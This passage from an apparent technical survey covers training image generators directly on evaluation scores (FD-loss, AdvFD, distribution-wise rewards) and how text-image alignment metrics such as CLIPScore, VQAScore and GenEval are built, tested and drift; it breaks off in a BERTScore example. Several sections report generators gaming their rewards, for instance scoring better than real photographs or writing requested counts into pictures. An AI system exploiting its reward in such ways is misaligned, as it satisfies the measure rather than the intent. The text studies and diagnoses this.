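A generator learns from gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Every term in FID's formula has a gradient, so in principle FID can serve as a loss. However, FID normally needs about 50,000 generated images, and one training step handles only roughly 64 to 1,024, because memory limits how many images gradients can pass through at once. A covariance matrix estimated from one batch would be badly wrong even for a perfect generator, as it was for Chen's samples of 512 real photographs.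 Yang and colleagues tested this kind of training on pMF-B, a small generator that produces an ImageNet picture in a single step. When they trained it on the distance of each batch alone, its FID got worse, rising from 3.31 to 3.84.

FD-loss computes its statistics over many images but sends gradients through only the newest ones. One version keeps a queue of, say, the last 50,000 embeddings. At each step the generator produces 1,024 new images, their embeddings replace the oldest ones in the queue, and the program computes the distance between the whole queue and the real photographs. It needs only the mean and covariance matrix of the photographs' embeddings, which are computed once beforehand. The program treats the older embeddings as constants, so gradients flow back through the new embeddings, the encoder and the new images to the generator, and only the generator's weights are updated.

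The other version stores no embeddings and updates a running average after each batch:

μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch

It does the same for M, the matrix of average products of pairs of embedding entries, and computes the covariance as M − μμᵀ. With β = 0.999, each batch moves the running average a thousandth of the way toward that batch's value. As with the queue, gradients pass only through the current batch.

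The one-number example used to explain FID also shows what a generator learns when trained on it. The real images had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. To lower the distance, a generated image with embedding x should move in proportion to −2 + 2(x − 4). The −2 comes from the difference in means and moves every image down. The 2(x − 4) comes from the difference in standard deviations and moves images away from 4, because the generated set is too uniform. An image at 2 should therefore move down, and one at 6 should move up, although this takes it further from the real mean. No image is trained to match a particular photograph, because the distance compares only the means and standard deviations of the two sets.

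The queue must be long, but its oldest embeddings come from earlier versions of the generator, so it can't be too long. pMF-B's FID fell to 0.89 with a queue of 50,000 embeddings, but only to 1.22 with 500,000. The running average with β = 0.999 gave the lowest FID, 0.81.

### One score from six encoders

Those scores all come from the encoder that supplied the training signal. For a broader measure, Yang and colleagues used FDr, the ratio from the previous section, which divides a generator's distance from the training images by the distance of 50,000 real validation images from the same training images. The constants 56.87 and 0.04 in the MOSS-Image score are these validation distances for ConvNeXt and MAE. FDr6 is the plain average of FDr over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 (SigLIP below) and CLIP.

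The table shows the results of Yang and colleagues training pMF-B on different encoders. All columns except FID give ratios, and lower is meant to be better in every column.

| Trained on | FID | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
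| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on SigLIP more than doubled the FID, to 7.71, but gave a much better FDr6 than training on Inception-v3. Yang and colleagues also judged that the models trained on newer encoders produced better-structured objects than the model with the record FID.

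However, FDr6 overstates the SigLIP run's improvement, because SigLIP is one of the six encoders. The SigLIP ratio accounts for more than half of the drop from 13.70 to 5.85. The average of the other five ratios fell less, from 10.23 to 6.30. The DINOv2, MAE and CLIP ratios improved, while the Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt ratios got worse. CLIP is not a fully independent check, since it learned from captions as SigLIP did. Training on Inception-v3 improved all five other ratios, but only by 20 percent on average, while the Inception-v3 ratio fell by 76 percent.

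Some encoders also influence the average much more than others. Before the extra training, SigLIP and CLIP accounted for two thirds of pMF-B's FDr6, and Inception-v3 accounted for 2 percent. Halving the SigLIP ratio would have lowered FDr6 by 2.6, while halving the Inception ratio would have lowered it by less than 0.2. A developer could therefore do well on FDr6 by concentrating on SigLIP and CLIP, the two encoders trained with captions.

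Training on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together worked best. It cut FDr6 by 69 percent and the average over the three held-out encoders (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) by 57 percent.

FID and FDr6 moved in opposite directions when Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to JiT, a generator that normally refines an image over 50 steps. They ran it for one step, treated the output as a finished image, and trained on the distance. After training on Inception-v3, the smallest version, JiT-B, had an FID of 0.76 and an FDr6 of 22.48, compared with 3.71 and 15.65 for the original run for all 50 steps. The higher FDr6 does not mean that training damaged a working one-step generator. Without further training, the next larger version, JiT-L, had an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215 when run for one step. The JiT-B result shows that a one-step model can score much better on FID than the 50-step original while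 most likely producing worse images. Training JiT-B with the three encoders together gave an FDr6 of 5.53.

### Scores better than those of real photographs

Training on Inception-v3 lowered the FID of the largest pMF model, pMF-H, to 0.72. Real validation images score 1.68, so by this measure the model's pictures are more like ImageNet than the validation images are.

This is possible because FD-loss fits the generator to the mean and covariance of the training images, while nobody adjusted the validation photographs to match them. The optimized noise that beat real photographs on FID had the same advantage.

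Training on more encoders reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it. After training on the three encoders, pMF-H had an FDr6 of 1.89, which suggests that its images still fall well short of real photographs. But its ratios were 0.46 for Inception-v3, 0.35 for MAE and 0.57 for ConvNeXt, which was not used in training. CLIP's ratio of 5.77 accounted for half of the total. Whether ImageNet generation looks solved still depends largely on which encoders are averaged.

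### Fréchet hacking

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the metric fail. They trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores, including the older Inception Score, at 100 times their usual learning rate. The model's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score reached 660, against 232 for real validation images. But its pictures had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts. FDr6, however, worsened to 50.66, reflecting the damage.

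Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, published in August, call this kind of failure "Fréchet hacking". They left pMF-B unchanged and trained a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, with a lower FID as the only goal. The pattern was plainly visible, but it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Inception-v3 embedded the damaged pictures in a way that brought the set closer to real photographs, which is worse than failing to detect the noise, because that would have left the score unchanged.

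The same thing can happen gradually in ordinary training. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception-v3, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4 percent between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, but the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 percent. A developer who monitored only FID would have kept training, when also monitoring a held-out encoder would have given them a reason to stop.

### An encoder that changes during training

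Gao and colleagues blame the fixed encoders. If the encoders never change, training never penalizes the artifacts they fail to detect. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three fixed encoders and adds a fourth that learns, starting as a copy of Inception-v3. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the generator's weights to reduce the distances measured by all four encoders. The other holds the generator fixed and changes the fourth encoder's weights to increase the distance it measures between real and generated images. Training can then penalize again artifacts that the fixed encoders no longer detect. The arrangement resembles a GAN, except that the second network produces embeddings instead of a real-or-fake score for each image.

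The learning encoder could increase the distance without finding any new difference, because multiplying all embeddings by 10 multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100. AdvFD prevents this by whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that those of real images always have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. In the one-number example, subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 makes the generated mean and standard deviation both 0.5, for a distance of 0.5² + (0.5 − 1)² = 0.5. If the encoder multiplies everything by 10, whitening subtracts 30 and divides by 20, and the distance is still 0.5. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its pictures degraded severely.

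AdvFD improved scores on both the held-out encoders and those used in training. For JiT-B, the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP fell from 8.45 with FD-loss to 6.03 with AdvFD. To help show whether AdvFD removes the hacking or moves it elsewhere, the table separates the two groups of encoders for the largest models. The averages for the trained encoders were calculated from the published FDr6 and held-out averages.

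| Generator | Training | SigLIP, Inception-v3, MAE (trained on) | ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP (held out) | Held out ÷ trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Original | 6.25 | 9.07 | 1.5 |
| JiT-H | FD-loss | 0.85 | 4.44 | 5.2 |
| JiT-H | AdvFD | 0.67 | 2.93 | 4.4 |
| pMF-H | Original | 7.65 | 6.09 | 0.8 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.6 |

FD-loss improved results on both groups of encoders, but much more on the encoders it used, and AdvFD hardly changed that imbalance. The ratio between the groups fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for JiT-H, still far above the original 1.5, and did not fall for pMF-H. AdvFD therefore seems to be a better way to train on the distance, at least for JiT, without preventing generators from specializing in the chosen encoders.

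A control experiment supports the idea that the fourth encoder has to keep learning. When Gao and colleagues froze it, JiT-B's held-out average was 8.71, slightly worse than without the encoder. Running plain FD-loss longer, to match AdvFD's computing time, didn't help either; the held-out average was 8.63. But FID also worsened in that run, from 1.00 to 1.71. Hacking should improve the target score, so something else had gone wrong, perhaps unstable training.

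The held-out encoders also influenced the choice of settings, so they were not strictly held out. Gao and colleagues compared several starting networks for the fourth encoder and several weights for its loss, and for JiT they used the settings that scored best on comparisons that included the held-out average. With so few options, this probably inflated the results only slightly. A bigger limitation is that they collected no human ratings, so they would not have recorded an artifact that all six encoders miss.

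### Generators that draw in tokens, and their decoders

FD-loss does not work directly on autoregressive generators, which build a picture from tokens chosen one after another from a fixed list. Each choice is discrete, so it has no useful gradient. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete picture, then runs the generator again over its own tokens to get new scores for every option. The image decoder receives the top-scoring token at each position, but the gradients are calculated as if it had received a probability-weighted blend of all the options. Across eight models, this reduced FID by an average of 41.4 percent and FDr6 by an average of 52.0 percent.

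Zhang and colleagues warn that FDr6 mixes encoders used in training with held-out ones. A later paper, *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives separate figures for each encoder on the same eight models. The distances for the held-out encoders, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, fell for every model, by between 23 and 69 percent, which is good evidence that the gains were not confined to the training encoders. One model's MAE distance worsened from 0.344 to 0.596, even though MAE was one of its training encoders. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues added up the raw distances. MAE's are fractions of 1 and SigLIP's are often above 10, so MAE had almost no influence on the training. Yang and colleagues had avoided this problem by dividing each distance by its own current value.

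The later paper's own method freezes the generator and trains only the decoder, the network that turns the generator's compressed output into pixels. Developers normally train decoders on compressed photographs, but in use decoders receive compressed pictures from a generator, which are slightly different. Fang and colleagues trained the decoder using the same three encoders as Zhang and colleagues. FDr6 fell by 34 to 60 percent for all 11 models tested, and it also fell when the generator had already had Fréchet training. For the largest model in one family, training the decoder took under five hours on one graphics card, compared with 1,489 hours for training the generator.

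The held-out columns are less reassuring here. The DINOv2 and CLIP distances improved for every model, but the ConvNeXt distance got worse for five of the 11 original models and nine of the 11 whose generators had already been trained this way. This has little effect on FDr6 because ConvNeXt's ratios are small. For TiTok-B-64, the worse ConvNeXt distance added 0.13 to FDr6, while the better SigLIP distance subtracted about 1.5.

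The decoders also became less accurate at reconstructing real photographs from their compressed form, and the pixel error grew for every model. A Fréchet distance doesn't compare each output with its input, so a decoder can alter a picture's details as long as the set as a whole has the right statistics. That may be harmless in an image generator, but it would be a serious defect in a tool for editing or compressing photographs.

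### Rewarding images for what they add to the set

Developers can also train a generator on FID with reinforcement learning. The generator produces images, each receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. This doesn't require gradients to pass through the encoder. Rewards usually come from a model that scores one image at a time, so they don't reward variety across images. FID is defined only for whole sets, so developers who use it need a way to reward each image for its contribution to the set's score.

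Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, start with a set of 5,000 generated images. They replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes and recompute FID. The new images receive a higher reward when the FID is lower. Every ten training steps, they regenerate the whole set with the current model.

They applied this to SiT-XL/2, a diffusion-type generator. FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77, and a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2, which was not used in training, fell by a similar proportion, from 230 to 165. When they instead trained the same generator with ImageReward, a model of human preferences that rates single images, FID rose to 34.26 and rainbow artifacts appeared. The images in each class also became nearly interchangeable, a collapse that the reward for the whole set avoided.

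The improvement is less impressive next to guidance, a simpler method. The starting score of 8.30 is typical of SiT-XL/2 without guidance. With guidance, the same model scored 2.12 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and its DINOv2 distance was 112. Like guidance, the reward also slightly increased quality and reduced variety. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.70 to 0.73, while recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones, fell from 0.75 to 0.73. The training may therefore have taught the model some of what guidance already provides.

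The gains also depended on how the images were produced. Training required a sampling method that adds random noise at each step, and Li and colleagues found almost no improvement with the noise-free method that developers often prefer. To avoid this problem, they used the reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of a model. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for one of the two models they tried and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the other. The second drop is just under 2 percent, which is small enough to be chance, judging by the variation across Dufour and colleagues' repeated training runs.

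Others calculate a separate reward for each image. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) bases it on how much FID would worsen if that image were removed from the set, and adds rewards that score each image on its own, including CLIPScore. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses the gradient of the FID formula to estimate how including the image would change FID. Under that scheme, the same image can receive a reward early in training and a penalty later, once the generator produces too many like it.

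### When people preferred the results

The best evidence that training on the distance can improve images comes from a human study by Yang and colleagues. Participants saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called it a tie. The study collected 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. In all three generator families tested, participants preferred the models trained with FD-loss to the originals. One of the originals was a JiT model that generates images in multiple steps, and participants preferred the images its FD-loss version generated in a single step.

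The participants also compared images from three generators with real photographs. Even with the best generator, pMF-H after FD-loss, they chose the photographs more often than the generated images. Its FID was 0.77, less than half that of the photographs.

All the FD-loss models in the study were trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together, with a low learning rate, so the votes support that recipe and not training on FID alone. The only evidence for training on Inception-v3 alone is the researchers' impression that pMF-B's images improved, plus modest gains on the other five encoders. When the generator had to learn to generate images in one step from scratch, as JiT did, the researchers found that Inception-v3 might provide too weak a training signal and could leave artifacts.

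The vote measured fidelity, and a grid of nine images shows little of the variety among thousands. Other figures suggest that variety also improved. For pMF-B, training on the three encoders raised recall from 0.52 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 of real validation images. Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.77, also closer to the real images' 0.75. The original model had been generating typical images, and matching the covariance made its output more varied.

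FD-loss can only pull a generator towards its reference images, so the choice of those images matters too. Yang and colleagues twice converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, into a one-step generator, using different reference images each time. The version trained with three million web photographs as its reference tended to produce pictures that looked photographic, while the version trained with 60,000 images made by OpenAI's GPT-4o took on that model's illustrated style.

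## Scoring whether an image matches its prompt

FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a text-to-image model drew cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats, its FID could stay the same. Developers have long used CLIPScore to check whether each image matches its prompt. It is based on the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the text.

### A score made for captions

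Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score for a different task, judging captions that software had written for photographs. Most earlier measures compared such a caption with several human-written ones. CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here v is the embedding of the image and c is the embedding of the caption prefixed with "A photo depicts". Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to 1.

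In a test against 17,000 expert ratings of how well captions described photographs, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 (out of 100) with the ratings. SPICE, an established measure that compares captions with human-written ones, had 44.9. In another test, one caption of each pair had a wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2 percent of the time. When people had written both captions and both were correct, it matched the majority's preference only 56.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

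The last two tests compare two captions for one photograph. Developers of text-to-image models instead compare images for one prompt, so anything in an image that changes its embedding can affect the result.

### A brown dog and a black cat

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog and a black cat" and the encoder outputs six numbers. The first four represent dog, cat, brown and black, the fifth weakly encodes which animal has which color, and the sixth represents a sofa. The prompt's embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0). The table compares it with the embeddings of four images.

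| Image | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog, black cat | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Black dog, brown cat | (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.2, 0) | 0.98 |
| Brown dog, black cat, on a sofa | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.97 |
| Brown dog only | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.70 |

The missing cat lowers the score a lot, but swapping the colors lowers it by only 0.02. The sofa lowers it slightly more than the swap does, so the picture with the wrong colors scores higher than the correct picture with a sofa.

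CLIP has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Winoground, the benchmark of paired captions that use the same words in a different order. On the examples that depend on attributes such as color, CLIP passed the group test 13.0 percent of the time, less often than random scores would.

### Asking questions about the picture

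A newer approach is to ask a model questions about the image. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to split each prompt into its elements and write questions and answers about them. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards any question where the two models' answers differ. The TIFA score is the share of the remaining questions that a visual question-answering model answers correctly from the image.

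For the example above, the questions might be "Is there a dog?", "Is there a cat?", "Is the dog brown?" and "Is the cat black?" If the model answers correctly, the image with swapped colors scores 2/4, or 0.5. TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

Lin and colleagues replaced the list of questions with a single one. Their VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to the answer "yes":

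VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

VQAScore uses a model that processes the image and a single question together instead of embedding them separately. Using one question also avoids the errors that come from splitting a prompt into several. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph), a method similar to TIFA, generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?" With a model that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose, VQAScore passed 59.4 percent of the attribute examples in Winoground.

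They also compared the scores with human judgments of whether generated images matched their prompts. Each figure in the table is roughly the percent chance that a matching image scores higher than a non-matching one, so 50 is no better than guessing. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images, and ImageReward is a similar model built on another network, BLIP.

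| Score | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| HPSv2 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 72.3 | 64.3 | 61.5 |
| ImageReward | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 |
| TIFA | 73.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| DSG | 78.8 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| VQAScore | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

CLIPScore was useless on DrawBench and weak on the other two. Training CLIP on preferences helped on DrawBench but did not make it track which words belong together. On the full Winoground set, the preference-trained models PickScore and HPSv2 passed the group test 6.8 percent and 4.0 percent of the time, both below the original CLIP's 7.8 percent.

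### A test with known errors

In these comparisons, TIFA and VQAScore were tested by their own developers, and Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) suspected that such tests favor the new method. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* presents their independent benchmark, T2IScoreScore, which has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images. They grouped the images for each prompt by their errors. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group might lack the fruit, another might show a blue shirt, and a third might have both errors. The benchmark compares two groups only when one has all the errors of the other plus at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether the missing fruit is worse than the wrong shirt.

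A good metric should give lower scores to images with more errors. Saxon and colleagues measured this "ordering" with a rank correlation. They also measured "separation", the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of neighboring groups. The table gives both on a scale of 100, with a separate column for errors that image generators made on their own. ALIGNScore is CLIPScore computed with a different encoder, and InstructBLIP and GPT-4V are the models that answered the questions.

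| Metric | Ordering | Ordering, generators' own errors | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
| TIFA, InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| TIFA, GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG, GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |

Saxon and colleagues conclude that embedding scores that take little computation are sufficient or even preferable for detecting such errors. DSG with GPT-4V takes about a million times as much computation as CLIPScore, yet its ordering score on the generators' own errors was less than four points higher.

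The ordering results support a limited version of this conclusion. They may understate how well the embedding scores do, because the measure penalizes a metric for giving slightly different scores to images with the same number of errors, and question-answering metrics produce more ties.

The separation results are much weaker evidence, because that measure doesn't depend on which group scored higher. Random scores would perfectly separate two groups of one image each, and would average 57 percent on groups of three. The benchmark's groups, which contain images with the same prompt and number of errors, average only 3.4 images, so a metric with continuous scores starts with a large advantage. On a third measure, which does depend on which group scored higher, DSG with GPT-4V scored 110.2 and CLIPScore 89.7.

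These results are compatible with CLIP's failures on Winoground. Many of the errors in T2IScoreScore are missing objects, which CLIP can detect, while the two captions in each Winoground example contain the same words in a different order. T2IScoreScore also did not include VQAScore. A developer could reasonably use CLIPScore to find images that lack something named in the prompt, but not to check whether the right animal is brown.

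### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

In the examples so far, the images did not depend on the score. OpenAI saw what can happen when they do while developing GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of making the model follow its prompt more closely.

CLIP guidance uses gradients from CLIP. At each step, as the generator removes noise, it also shifts the unfinished picture in the direction that increases the dot product of the image and prompt embeddings. Nichol and colleagues trained a special CLIP on noisy images for this. Classifier-free guidance doesn't use CLIP. The generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor s:

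guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

CLIP guidance looked better on CLIP score and FID together, because it could raise the CLIP score much more. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that exploit quirks of the network without matching the prompt any better. They therefore showed people pairs of images and asked which was more realistic and which fitted the caption better, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question.

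People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance for both realism and fit to the caption. The published ratings imply that its images would win about 71 percent of comparisons on realism and 62 percent on fit, counting a tie as half a win. They also imply that CLIP guidance would beat unguided images about 69 percent of the time on fit, but only 52 percent of the time on realism.

One CLIP model guided the images and another computed the scores. The scoring model was a smaller public version that had never been trained on noisy images, and its training data only partly overlapped with the guiding model's. The scores were still misleading, so a held-out encoder from the same family may offer little protection.

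Using CLIP only to choose among finished images seems safer. GLIDE's images matched the caption better than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, in 83 percent of comparisons. Using CLIP to select the best of many DALL-E images reduced GLIDE's share to 71 percent. A better scoring method makes selection more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) reports that choosing among three to nine images with VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as choosing with PickScore or ImageReward.

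### Training on preference models

Researchers built PickScore and HPSv2 to match human preferences more closely than CLIP does. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) treats predicting a preference as a form of image classification, so it starts from CLIP's existing weights. Developers soon used these models' scores as rewards for training image generators.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the gradient of a reward back through the diffusion steps to the generator. Using 45 animal names as prompts, they trained Stable Diffusion to maximize the score from LAION's CLIP-based aesthetic predictor. The images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. Training on the HPSv2 reward instead tended to make images more colorful and less photographic.

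Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run where the HPSv2 score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severely oversaturated colors. The paper attributes part of this to GRPO, a common training method that generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 therefore become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, as 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 would. Tiny differences, which may reflect only the reward model's quirks, influence training as much as large ones.

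In the most systematic study, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked it with other metrics. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for getting the requested objects and relations right. Training on an object detector did the opposite, and produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. The researchers also looked at the images and found structural errors under every reward, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

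To find out why training did not remove these errors, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in 84, so it may favor artifacts. ImageReward was the best existing reward, with 133 correct and 7 ties.

Rewards based on question answering have weaknesses too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a generator that was rewarded when a question-answering model answered that an image contained the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture. This resembles the effect of printed text on CLIP filtering, except that here the exploit arose from training alone.

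### Which safeguards helped

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the images deteriorate, which requires a person or a second metric to detect the damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping early limits the harm but does not remove its cause. Another common method, KL regularization, penalizes the model for moving too far from the original generator. Clark and colleagues also weakened the effect after training by scaling down the weights that training had added.

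Combining rewards helps only partly. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS and the object detector together, the scores improved more steadily, but the images still had oversaturated colors and artifacts. Neither reward penalized a third arm, so their sum could not either.

*Pref-GRPO* replaces absolute scores with preferences between pairs of images, which spreads the rewards more widely within each group. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, kept its original style and did not collapse.

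Hong and colleagues instead added a reward for the missing property. Their ArtifactReward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question automatically, using only about 200 labeled examples. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images from two sizes of Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark, where higher is better.

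| Generator | Reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS alone made the larger generator's images less realistic, though GPT-4o rated the smaller generator's images better in every respect. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism for both, with some loss in aesthetics. Human ratings would strengthen the evidence, since GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL may fail to detect the same defects.

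### What developers use now

CLIPScore is still in use, and Aubin and colleagues reported it alongside GenEval for MONET in 2026. But most new benchmarks use models that can answer questions about images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) illustrates the current mixture, using PickScore, GenEval's object detector, and two general vision-language models as judges. One of the judges also answers four yes-or-no questions about every image to detect visual styles that nobody asked for. Such a check could catch the oversaturated look that HPS encourages.

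GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colors and positions. An object detector finds the objects, and CLIP judges the color of each one separately, so it doesn't have to work out which color belongs to which object. Its scores agreed well with human judgments when it appeared in 2023, but Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that this is no longer true. They collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people judged correct for six of those generators.

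| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap reached 17.7 points for Gemini, while papers often report gains of only two or three points. The rankings also differed, with people rating Gemini best and GenEval placing it third of these six. Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift". GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. It can miss a table that a newer generator draws differently. With more detailed versions of the prompts, Gemini's human score rose to 96.7 percent, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

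A later check supports this. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. Because the audit covered only rejected images, it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

Question-answering scores can drift too. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three generations of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language model. Each model's scores matched human judgments well for images from generators older than the model, but less well for images from newer generators.

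Their replacement, Soft-TIFA, uses one question for each object, attribute and relation, and combines the probabilities of the right answers. For the dog and cat with swapped colors, these might be 0.95 for each animal and 0.1 for each color. The ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 0.31, because low probabilities pull it down more. On the new benchmark, the geometric mean separated correct from incorrect images slightly better than VQAScore (94.5 against 92.4, where guessing scores 50) and drifted less. Its scores were still too high, giving Gemini 44.6 percent on prompts where people gave it 31.0.

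Other developers train their own judge models. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) describes one trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs that experts had rated. General-purpose models may be enough for specialized subjects. *GenExam* (2025), a test of how well models draw diagrams and other academic images, found that GPT-5's scores correlated well with those of five experts, while CLIPScore and VQAScore failed to measure whether the images were correct.

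But agreement between a judge and people is often modest. The model that reviews images in *Generation Navigator* (2026) agreed with people on about 70 percent of the pairs that neither had scored as a tie. *Generation Navigator* uses the same model in training and evaluation, so its scores could overstate the improvement. In GLIDE, CLIP scores were misleading even though a different CLIP model had guided image generation.

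## Scoring generated text with embeddings

A translation or summary can be worded correctly in many ways, so developers need a score that compares meaning. For years they scored machine translations by their overlap with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and chrF counts shared character sequences. Both penalize a good synonym, and BLEU penalizes it as much as an antonym.

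### Matching tokens with BERTScore

*BERTScore* (2019) replaces exact matches with embeddings. BERT or a similar encoder produces an embedding for each token in the generated text and the reference. The program then computes the cosine similarity between every generated token and every reference token. The table shows made-up similarities for the reference "Green left in 1970" and the translation "Green departed in 1980".

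| | Green | left | in | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
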